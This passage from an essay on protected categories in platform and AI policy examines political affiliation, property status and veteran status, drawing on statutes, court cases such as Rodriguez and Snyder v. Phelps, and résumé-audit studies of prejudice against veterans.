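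At least one American law may already require equal treatment. The D.C. Council's *D.C. Code § 2-1402.31* forbids denying anyone the full and equal enjoyment of services because of political affiliation. The D.C. Council's *Code of the District of Columbia, Chapter 14. Human Rights* applies this to anyone who provides a service to a person in the District, even if the provider has no premises there or charges nothing. Read literally, that includes a chatbot. A developer whose model gave worse answers to Republicans in Washington could therefore be breaking the law. The same law doesn't mention veterans, so it wouldn't prohibit giving them worse answers.

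The District defines political affiliation as belonging to or endorsing a party. Persuasion's *A Better Remedy for Cancel Culture* contrasts this with Seattle's employment law, which covers any idea or belief about the purpose or conduct of government, whether or not a party holds it. An AI developer would have to choose between them. The narrow definition is easy to apply but would not help an anarchist or a monarchist. The broad one would help both, as well as people who believe the government should be overthrown.

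There are still arguments against including political opinion, even for AI. *Political Discrimination by Private Employers* opposes a legal right against such discrimination at work, partly because American politics is so polarised. An employer may reasonably not want a manager who thinks half the staff are traitors. That reason applies less to a chatbot, which doesn't work alongside its users. But a chatbot sometimes has to judge what a user might do, and if a declared member of a violent movement asks about explosives, his membership is relevant. It is sensible to refuse him the chemistry, but refusing to help with his tax return because of his views would be discrimination.

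A developer could deal with this by writing two rules. One would cover what the model may write about people and leave political opinion off its list. The other would cover how the model treats its users and include political opinion. Google's LaMDA researchers gave up the second when they replaced the AI Principles' list, which named political belief, with YouTube's. Leaving out political opinion made sense in a rule about insults, but they carried the omission into a rule about unjust impacts. LaMDA's separate rule against taking sides in party politics affects what users hear about the parties, but it doesn't stop the model from giving worse help to a user who belongs to one.

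### Property

Property is unusual among the treaty grounds in that modern lists of every kind tend to omit it. John Humphrey, the Canadian lawyer who wrote the first draft of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1947, left it out of his article on discrimination, which named race, sex, language, religion and political creed. By that December, the UN Commission on Human Rights had a draft that added "property status" and national or social origin. Soviet delegates pressed during the drafting for wording against class privilege, and "birth" was added in 1948. The final text has "property, birth or other status", and the two covenants of 1966 repeat it.

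The ban on discrimination based on property protects people who own nothing as well as people who own a lot. It is separate from the right to own property, which has its own article in the Declaration. States could not agree on that right during the Cold War and left it out of both covenants, but they kept property as a ground of discrimination.

In General Comment No. 20, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights reads property status broadly, to include land, goods and income "or the lack of it". A city would discriminate on this ground if it refused to connect a shanty town to the water supply because the residents had no title to their land. The Committee deals separately with a person's "economic and social situation", and describes the stigma that poor and homeless people face and the worse schooling and health care they often get as a result.

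American constitutional law took a different direction in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973). Texas paid for its schools partly through local property taxes, so districts with expensive houses could raise more money at lower tax rates. Edgewood, a poor and mostly Mexican-American district in San Antonio, had the highest tax rate in the area but only $356 to spend per pupil in 1967–68, while nearby Alamo Heights had $594 at a lower rate. Demetrio Rodriguez and other Edgewood parents argued that this denied their children equal protection of the laws.

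They lost by five votes to four. Courts apply their strictest review to laws that use a "suspect" classification, such as race, or interfere with a fundamental right. The majority held that education was not a fundamental right under the Constitution, and it refused to treat the families as a suspect class. It reasoned that poor people did not all live in poor districts and that no child had been shut out of school completely. It found the supposed class "large, diverse, and amorphous", without the history of deliberate mistreatment or the political powerlessness that would justify special protection from the courts. In *Harris v. McRae* (1980) the Court said directly that poverty, standing alone, is not a suspect classification.

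The lack of a statute explains more directly than *Rodriguez* why property is missing from the lists. The Constitution restrains governments and places no duty on YouTube. Veterans, old people and disabled people are not suspect classes either, but they are on employers' lists because Congress passed statutes about them. Congress has never passed a general law against refusing to hire people because they are poor. If the Court had decided *Rodriguez* the other way in 1973, lawyers might have come to think of poverty as something like race, and such a law might have followed.

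A statute of that kind would be difficult to write, because landlords need to know whether applicants can pay the rent and banks need to consider borrowers' income. Legislators therefore tend to target specific kinds of unfairness. The District of Columbia bars most employers from looking at a job applicant's credit history, with exceptions for the police and for jobs with access to personal financial information. It also bars businesses from turning customers away over their source of income. California's policy on housing discrimination also names source of income, but the employment list in the same statute does not, so here too a drafter who copied from employment law would have left it out.

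Snapchat, which added socio-economic status in 2021, is the only large platform in the study by Mchangama and colleagues that lists anything close to property. The researchers have the same doubts about this ground under Article 19 of the ICCPR as about veteran status, and they may be right. Socio-economic status covers the rich too, so Snapchat's rule, read literally, protects billionaires from being demeaned for their wealth. Arguments about class are a large part of politics, so the case for leaving out political opinion also applies here.

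The effect on what Snapchat removes is unclear. The company took action on 77,587 posts for hate speech in the second half of 2020 and 121,639 in the first half of 2021, after nearly doubling its list of protected categories. The number fell to 93,341 in the next six months. Mchangama and colleagues conclude that policy changes alone can't account for the rise. Snapchat's totals don't separate attacks on poor people from attacks on anyone else.

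For AI systems, as with politics, the stronger argument concerns treatment. A chatbot that gives less thorough advice about a tax bill to someone who mentions food stamps harms that person, but a policy against insults wouldn't cover it. A flat ban on treating people differently by wealth would be wrong here too, because someone with $200 in savings needs different financial advice from someone with $2 million. A useful rule would have to forbid worse help while allowing different help. Salesforce and Anthropic have adopted a narrower ban from the EU's AI Act, on exploiting people's economic situation. It would prohibit a customer from building a chatbot to push payday loans on people who have just lost their jobs, but it wouldn't cover the less thorough tax advice.

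## Other explanations and the case for protecting veterans

Google isn't known to have explained why its advertising rule of May 2005 named veterans. An employer's list is the most likely source, but the drafter could also have been reacting to abuse of soldiers during the Iraq war, working from a hate-crime law, trying to look politically balanced or taking advice from outside experts. Each of these would have left different evidence. Research on prejudice against veterans helps to answer the separate question of whether they deserve a place on the list.

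### Abuse of soldiers during the Iraq war

If abuse prompted the rule, the abuse should have come first, and the rule should cover the people who were abused. The best-known abuse came from the Westboro Baptist Church, a congregation in Topeka, Kansas, which taught that God was killing American soldiers because the United States tolerated homosexuality. From 2005 its members picketed soldiers' funerals with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers", according to the Anti-Defamation League's profile, *Westboro Baptist Church*.

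The earliest of these pickets with a known date was on 27 June 2005, seven weeks after the blog Perrspectives quoted Google's list. Fourteen people from the church demonstrated at the funeral of Staff Sergeant Christopher Piper in Marblehead, Massachusetts, as the Los Angeles Times' *Protest at Soldier's Funeral Brings a Massachusetts Town Together* reported. The church may have picketed other soldiers' funerals earlier that year, but most of the publicity came later. In August, veterans and bereaved parents denounced the church at a gathering in Chicago, according to Windy City Times' *Veterans Slam Anti-Gay Demonstrations at Funerals* (2005).

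The main court case arose from the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a marine, which Westboro Baptist Church picketed on 10 March 2006, according to the Digital Media Law Project. His father sued the church that June. JURIST's *Federal lawsuit filed against military funeral protesters* (2006) called it the first such lawsuit by a service member's family. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the church because the picketers had been speaking about public issues in a public place.

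The pickets came before YouTube's 2008 list. But that list almost certainly came from the advertising rule or its source, so at most, the pickets gave someone a reason to keep veterans on it.

The word "veteran" is also a poor fit for what the church did. The dead men had been serving soldiers, and the people who had to listen were their families. Someone drafting a rule with these funerals in mind would probably have named soldiers and their relatives, much as YouTube later protected victims of violent events "and their kin". According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Westboro Baptist Timeline*, the church objected that soldiers had joined an army that included gay people. YouTube's rules already covered hatred of gay people in 2006.

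By May 2005 the war had lasted two years, so the drafter may have known of other abuse that attracted less attention. Some politicians evidently thought the armed forces needed more protection. In 2003 Congress passed an act to protect veterans' memorials, and California created special crimes for attacks on soldiers. The general mood during the war could have influenced the drafter, but no particular incident is known to have done so.

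### Hate-crime laws

Hate-crime laws increase the punishment for crimes such as assault when the attacker chose the victim out of bias. They deal with hatred, so they are a more natural model for a hate-speech rule than employment law. This explanation works only if a hate-crime law named military service before May 2005.

Vermont's 1990 hate crime law covered crimes motivated by the victim's "service in the armed forces of the United States", as well as race, color, religion, sex, national origin, ancestry, age, handicap and sexual orientation. *An Analysis of the Constitutionality of the Vermont Hate Motivated Crimes Statute*, a 1994 article in the Vermont Law Review, quotes the text. A crime that normally carried up to a year in prison could bring two years if the attacker had one of these motives. The case that tested the law concerned two men who beat Sal Inglima near a Burlington bar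 popular with gay people, and had nothing to do with soldiers.

Vermont's list is close to Google's. Every item in Google's advertising rule has a counterpart in Vermont's 1990 text except gender identity, which appears in the current law in the Vermont General Assembly's *The Vermont Statutes Online*. Both lists put military service directly after age and leave out marital status, which many employers' lists include.

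The wording is less similar. Google wrote "veteran status", the standard phrase in American personnel documents, while Vermont's law refers to service and doesn't use the word "veteran". It would also be odd for a Californian company to consult the criminal code of a small state 2,500 miles away. The first five items in Vermont's law are the five grounds in Title VII, so its drafters had probably looked at employment discrimination law. Even if Google did use a hate-crime list, part of it may have come from employment law.

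California, where Google is based, has a law that is less like Google's rule. Justia's *CA Penal Code § 241.8* (2023) reproduces a provision, in effect since 1 January 2004, that makes it a crime to assault a member of the United States Armed Forces "because of" their service. The prosecution must show that "bias motivation" was a substantial factor. A companion provision, in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 243.10* (2004), covers battery, which requires physical contact. Both crimes carry up to a year in jail and a $2,000 fine.

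| Law | In force from | Victims it covers | Former service members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | May 1990 | People attacked over service in the US armed forces | Apparently covered |
| California | January 2004 | Members of the US armed forces | Not mentioned |
| Federal | October 2009 | Members of the US armed forces and their immediate families | Covered for five years after discharge |

Congress created the federal crime too late to influence Google's list or YouTube's. But the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Prohibition on attacks on United States servicemen on account of service* (2024) shows that legislators concerned with violence protected serving soldiers, their families and people who had recently left the forces. The law does not cover someone who left in 1983, whereas a hate-speech rule that lists "veteran status" protects that person for life and may not protect a serving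 soldier at all.

Hate-crime law is the strongest rival explanation, because the dates allow it and Vermont's list matches well. An equal-opportunity statement is still a more likely source, since it has the right phrase and Google's staff would have seen such statements regularly.

### Political balance

Technology companies could have added veterans to reassure conservatives, since the companies have often faced accusations of left-wing bias and veterans are popular with conservatives. But a company with that motive would want conservatives to notice, and Google and YouTube don't seem to have advertised the addition.

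The dates also give this explanation little support. In 2004 most of the known complaints about political ads came from the left, including an environmental group, a trade union and opponents of President Bush. Protecting veterans would not have satisfied them. Conservatives complained of bias after Google removed an ad attacking Nancy Pelosi, but that dispute began only nine days before Perrspectives quoted the list. Google could have rewritten its rule in that time, but protecting veterans would have been a strange response to an argument about ads that called politicians corrupt.

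Support for veterans also comes from both parties. The bill that created California's 2003 crimes came from a Republican, according to *Criminal Justice and Judiciary*, a California Senate digest of that year's bills. A legislature with a Democratic majority passed the bill.

Still, a company could want to look even-handed without leaving a record of it, so this motive can't be ruled out. It is more plausible as a reason for keeping veterans on the list than for adding them.

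### Outside experts

If experts recommended including veterans, there should have been a consultation before May 2005, or at least an expert with a reason to raise the subject. The consultation Google has described was part of its 2019 policy review. YouTube's leaflet lists civil rights among the fields of expertise, but not veterans' affairs.

A civil rights lawyer might well suggest adding veterans to a company's list, but would probably know about the category from employment law, so employment law would still be the source.

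### Britain and France

Britain also sent troops to Iraq and Afghanistan, but its main discrimination law, the Equality Act 2010, still doesn't list veterans as a protected group. In July 2012 the government agreed to cross-party talks on new rights for former members of the forces, according to The Guardian's *Discrimination against armed forces could become illegal* (2012).

In January 2026 campaigners opened a petition to make veteran status a protected characteristic. Parallel Parliament's *Recognise 'Veteran' as a protected characteristic in law* (2026) recorded 7,590 signatures and projected a final total of about 7,900, short of the 10,000 needed for a government response. The campaigner behind it, Mr Fawcett, left the forces in his early twenties after a serious injury. He told GB News that he had "faced a lot of disadvantages" because of his service.

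Britain's main alternative is the Armed Forces Covenant, a promise that people who serve or have served will get fair treatment. When the government decided to make part of it a legal duty, officials had to consider how this would affect people with the Equality Act's protected characteristics. The Ministry of Defence's *Public Sector Equality Duty (PSED) Assessment for The Armed Forces Covenant Duty* (2021) records that analysis. British law thus treats help for veterans as a separate policy from the protection of those groups.

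Veterans can use the Equality Act if they have one of the nine protected characteristics, but not always against the military. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *L & Anor v Ministry of Defence* (2025), two veterans claimed disability discrimination, one of whom had lost his post for reasons connected with an HIV diagnosis. The tribunal ruled against both, finding that Parliament had long excluded service in the armed forces from disability discrimination law and that the exclusion applied before, during and after service, according to Guildhall Chambers' *Employment Appeal Tribunal judgment* (2026).

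A British drafter who started from the country's main list of protected characteristics would leave veterans out, even if they admired soldiers. This supports the view that whether veteran status is included depends on the list a drafter starts from. The support is only rough, because a statute and a website's rules have different purposes.

France has a rule that responds to hatred of one group of former fighters, the harkis. They were Algerians who served as auxiliaries with the French army during Algeria's war of independence. When the war ended in 1962, France left most of them behind, and Algerians killed thousands as traitors. Many of those who reached France spent years in camps. Article 5 of a law of 23 February 2005 forbids insulting or defaming people for being, or supposedly being, harkis. The law provided no punishment until parliament added one in 2012.

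The French ban appeared ten weeks before the first known copy of Google's list, almost certainly by coincidence. The French parliament named a specific group with a particular history, whereas Google's drafter used a phrase from American personnel forms that covers all veterans, in any country.

### Research on prejudice against veterans

An item copied without much thought may still belong on the list. Rejecting an idea because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. If employers or the public are prejudiced against veterans, that prejudice may justify protecting them, even if the drafter never considered it.

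The clearest signs of prejudice come from the years after the Vietnam War. *Women's Work after War* (Kleykamp, 2010) describes two studies from the 1980s. In one, Bordieri and Drehmer showed middle managers the profiles of two equally qualified applicants, one of whom had served in Vietnam. The managers were less willing to recommend the Vietnam veteran and thought he was more likely to have psychological problems. The other applicant seems to have been a veteran who had served in the United States, so the study probably measured the stigma of having served in Vietnam rather than of military service in general.

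The other study, by D'Anton, surveyed more than 500 personnel officers. Among Black applicants, they preferred veterans to nonveterans and rated combat veterans highest, but among white applicants they rated combat veterans lowest. Participants in both studies knew researchers were watching and weren't filling a real job.

Later experiments avoided this problem by sending made-up résumés to real employers and counting the replies. In *A Great Place to Start*, Kleykamp (2009) faxed résumés for entry-level jobs in a large city. The résumés differed only in whether the applicant's experience was military or civilian. Employers preferred Black veterans with administrative experience to Black civilians. Veterans from the combat arms, such as the infantry, had no such advantage, whatever their race, and got fewer replies than veterans who had done office work. Few employers replied, so small differences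 are hard to interpret.

In the 2010 study, Kleykamp sent three women's résumés for each job to an employer in a large Midwestern city. One was from a veteran with four years as an army personnel clerk, including time in Iraq. The other two were from civilians with similar office experience, one with a high school diploma and the other with a college degree. The résumés had names typical of white women at 306 employers and names typical of Black women at 294.

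| Applicant | Replies to white applicants | Replies to Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| Civilian, high school diploma | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Civilian, college degree | 3.4% | 4.0% |

Kleykamp found no evidence of discrimination against the veterans and concluded that employers preferred them. The second conclusion is a little too strong. Among the white applicants, the veteran's lead over the high school graduate was about eight replies out of 306, and neither lead over a high school graduate was statistically significant. Only the lead over the college graduate was significant, and employers may have considered her overqualified. The veteran had also done a job that exists in every large company, so a veteran from a combat job, such as a machine-gunner, might have fared worse.

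Veterans can have trouble finding work for reasons other than prejudice. Kleykamp (2013) analysed national survey data from 2005 to 2011 and found that the usual comparisons understated the effect of service on men's unemployment. But military service seemed to help people with only a high school diploma to advance. Unemployment figures can't show how much of the problem is prejudice and how much is a lack of civilian experience or contacts.

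Research on stereotypes helps show what the prejudice consists of. In experiments by researchers at Duke University and elsewhere, people tended to see veterans as brave, calm under pressure and good at getting things done. But they preferred equally qualified civilians for jobs requiring social and emotional skills, according to I-Connect007's *Research Shows Military Service Can Hurt Some Job Seekers' Prospects*. That preference largely disappeared when the veteran's résumé mentioned calming distressed animals at a shelter, Air Force Times' *Do veterans lack social-emotional skills* (2019) reported.

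Veterans' organisations disagreed about the study. The head of Iraq and Afghanistan Veterans of America said it confirmed a bias veterans had long known about. Louis Celli of the American Legion objected that the results promoted the image of the veteran as a "brooding lone wolf". Publicising a stereotype can spread it, but an employer who thinks veterans are cold will keep rejecting them for nursing jobs whether or not anyone publishes a study.

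### Do veterans meet Google's test?

Google's newer rules list veteran status and any other characteristic "associated with systemic discrimination or marginalization". The company doesn't define these words. On an ordinary reading, systemic discrimination is a pattern built into institutions such as employers, courts and schools, not just the prejudice of a few managers.

American veterans as a whole probably don't meet that test. The government gives them preference in hiring, and the effect is visible in where they work. Among young women who had served since September 2001, more than a third of white women and nearly half of Black women worked in the public sector, according to Kleykamp. The public also treats veterans with respect. When Westboro's 14 picketers came to Marblehead, about a thousand people stood outside the church in support of Piper's family, several thousand more lined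 the route to the cemetery, and a police pipe band drowned out the shouting.

Some veterans have a much better claim. White Vietnam veterans applying for jobs in the early 1980s might have met the test, and the harkis would have. Former infantrymen whom employers suspect of being violent may meet it now. But none of these groups is typical of the people "veteran status" covers.

Google could reply that "associated with" is a loose phrase, and that it doesn't apply the test strictly to the other items on its list either. The rule protects white Americans, who don't face systemic discrimination, because it names race, which is associated with such discrimination. This defence works less well for veteran status. Race covers groups that face systemic discrimination as well as groups that don't, while American veterans have mostly been treated favourably. Google's test would therefore be a weak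 argument for adding veterans if they weren't already on the list.

### Should the item stay?

There are good reasons to protect people from hatred besides systemic discrimination. Veterans can't undo their service. Many of the world's veterans were conscripts, and even volunteers didn't choose the wars their governments sent them to fight. Telling employers in a video that all former soldiers are unstable could do real damage, because managers already believed this in the 1980s. Banning such a video would prevent very little debate.

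The case against protecting veterans is that armies use force on behalf of governments, so people need to be able to criticise those who serve in them harshly. The hardest examples concern alleged war crimes. Suppose soldiers from one regiment killed prisoners and their comrades covered it up. A victim's brother posts a video saying that everyone who served in that regiment is a murderer. He is accusing people of a crime, but also condemning thousands of veterans because of where they served, and some of them probably knew nothing about the killings. A moderator can't investigate the killings, and removing the video might silence the only witness willing to speak.

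The phrase "veteran status" also protects people whom few would want to protect. Every March, a procession in Riga commemorates Latvians who fought in the Waffen-SS. YouTube's policy, read literally, forbids calling the surviving veterans vermin for having served. Some of them were conscripts, and protecting them may be right, but the policy would give the same protection to a volunteer who had guarded a concentration camp.

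Rules with an obviously good purpose can cause similar trouble. Forty-one states and the federal government passed laws to limit funeral pickets, according to ADL. Hardly anyone sympathised with the picketers, but the Rutherford Institute's *The Deplorable Speech of Westboro Baptist Church* argued that the federal law was so broad that a mourner carrying an American flag might break it. Bill Audette, a member of a Vietnam veterans' group who came to Piper's funeral out of a sense of duty, told the Los Angeles Times that the church had "every right under the Constitution" to protest, though not there.

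A platform could keep most of the benefit with a narrower rule. It could ban threats against former soldiers and claims that they are all diseased or subhuman, but allow accusations about what an army or unit did, even sweeping and unfair ones. The victim's brother could then post his video. If he called the regiment's veterans animals, the platform would still have to decide whether to make an exception for him.

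The research supports a rule against hiring discrimination more strongly than one against insults, because the experiments measured how employers chose between applicants, not hatred or online abuse. They suggest that hiring software trained on employers' past decisions could mark down a former infantryman who applies to work in a nursing home. It would be sensible to test such software for bias against veterans.
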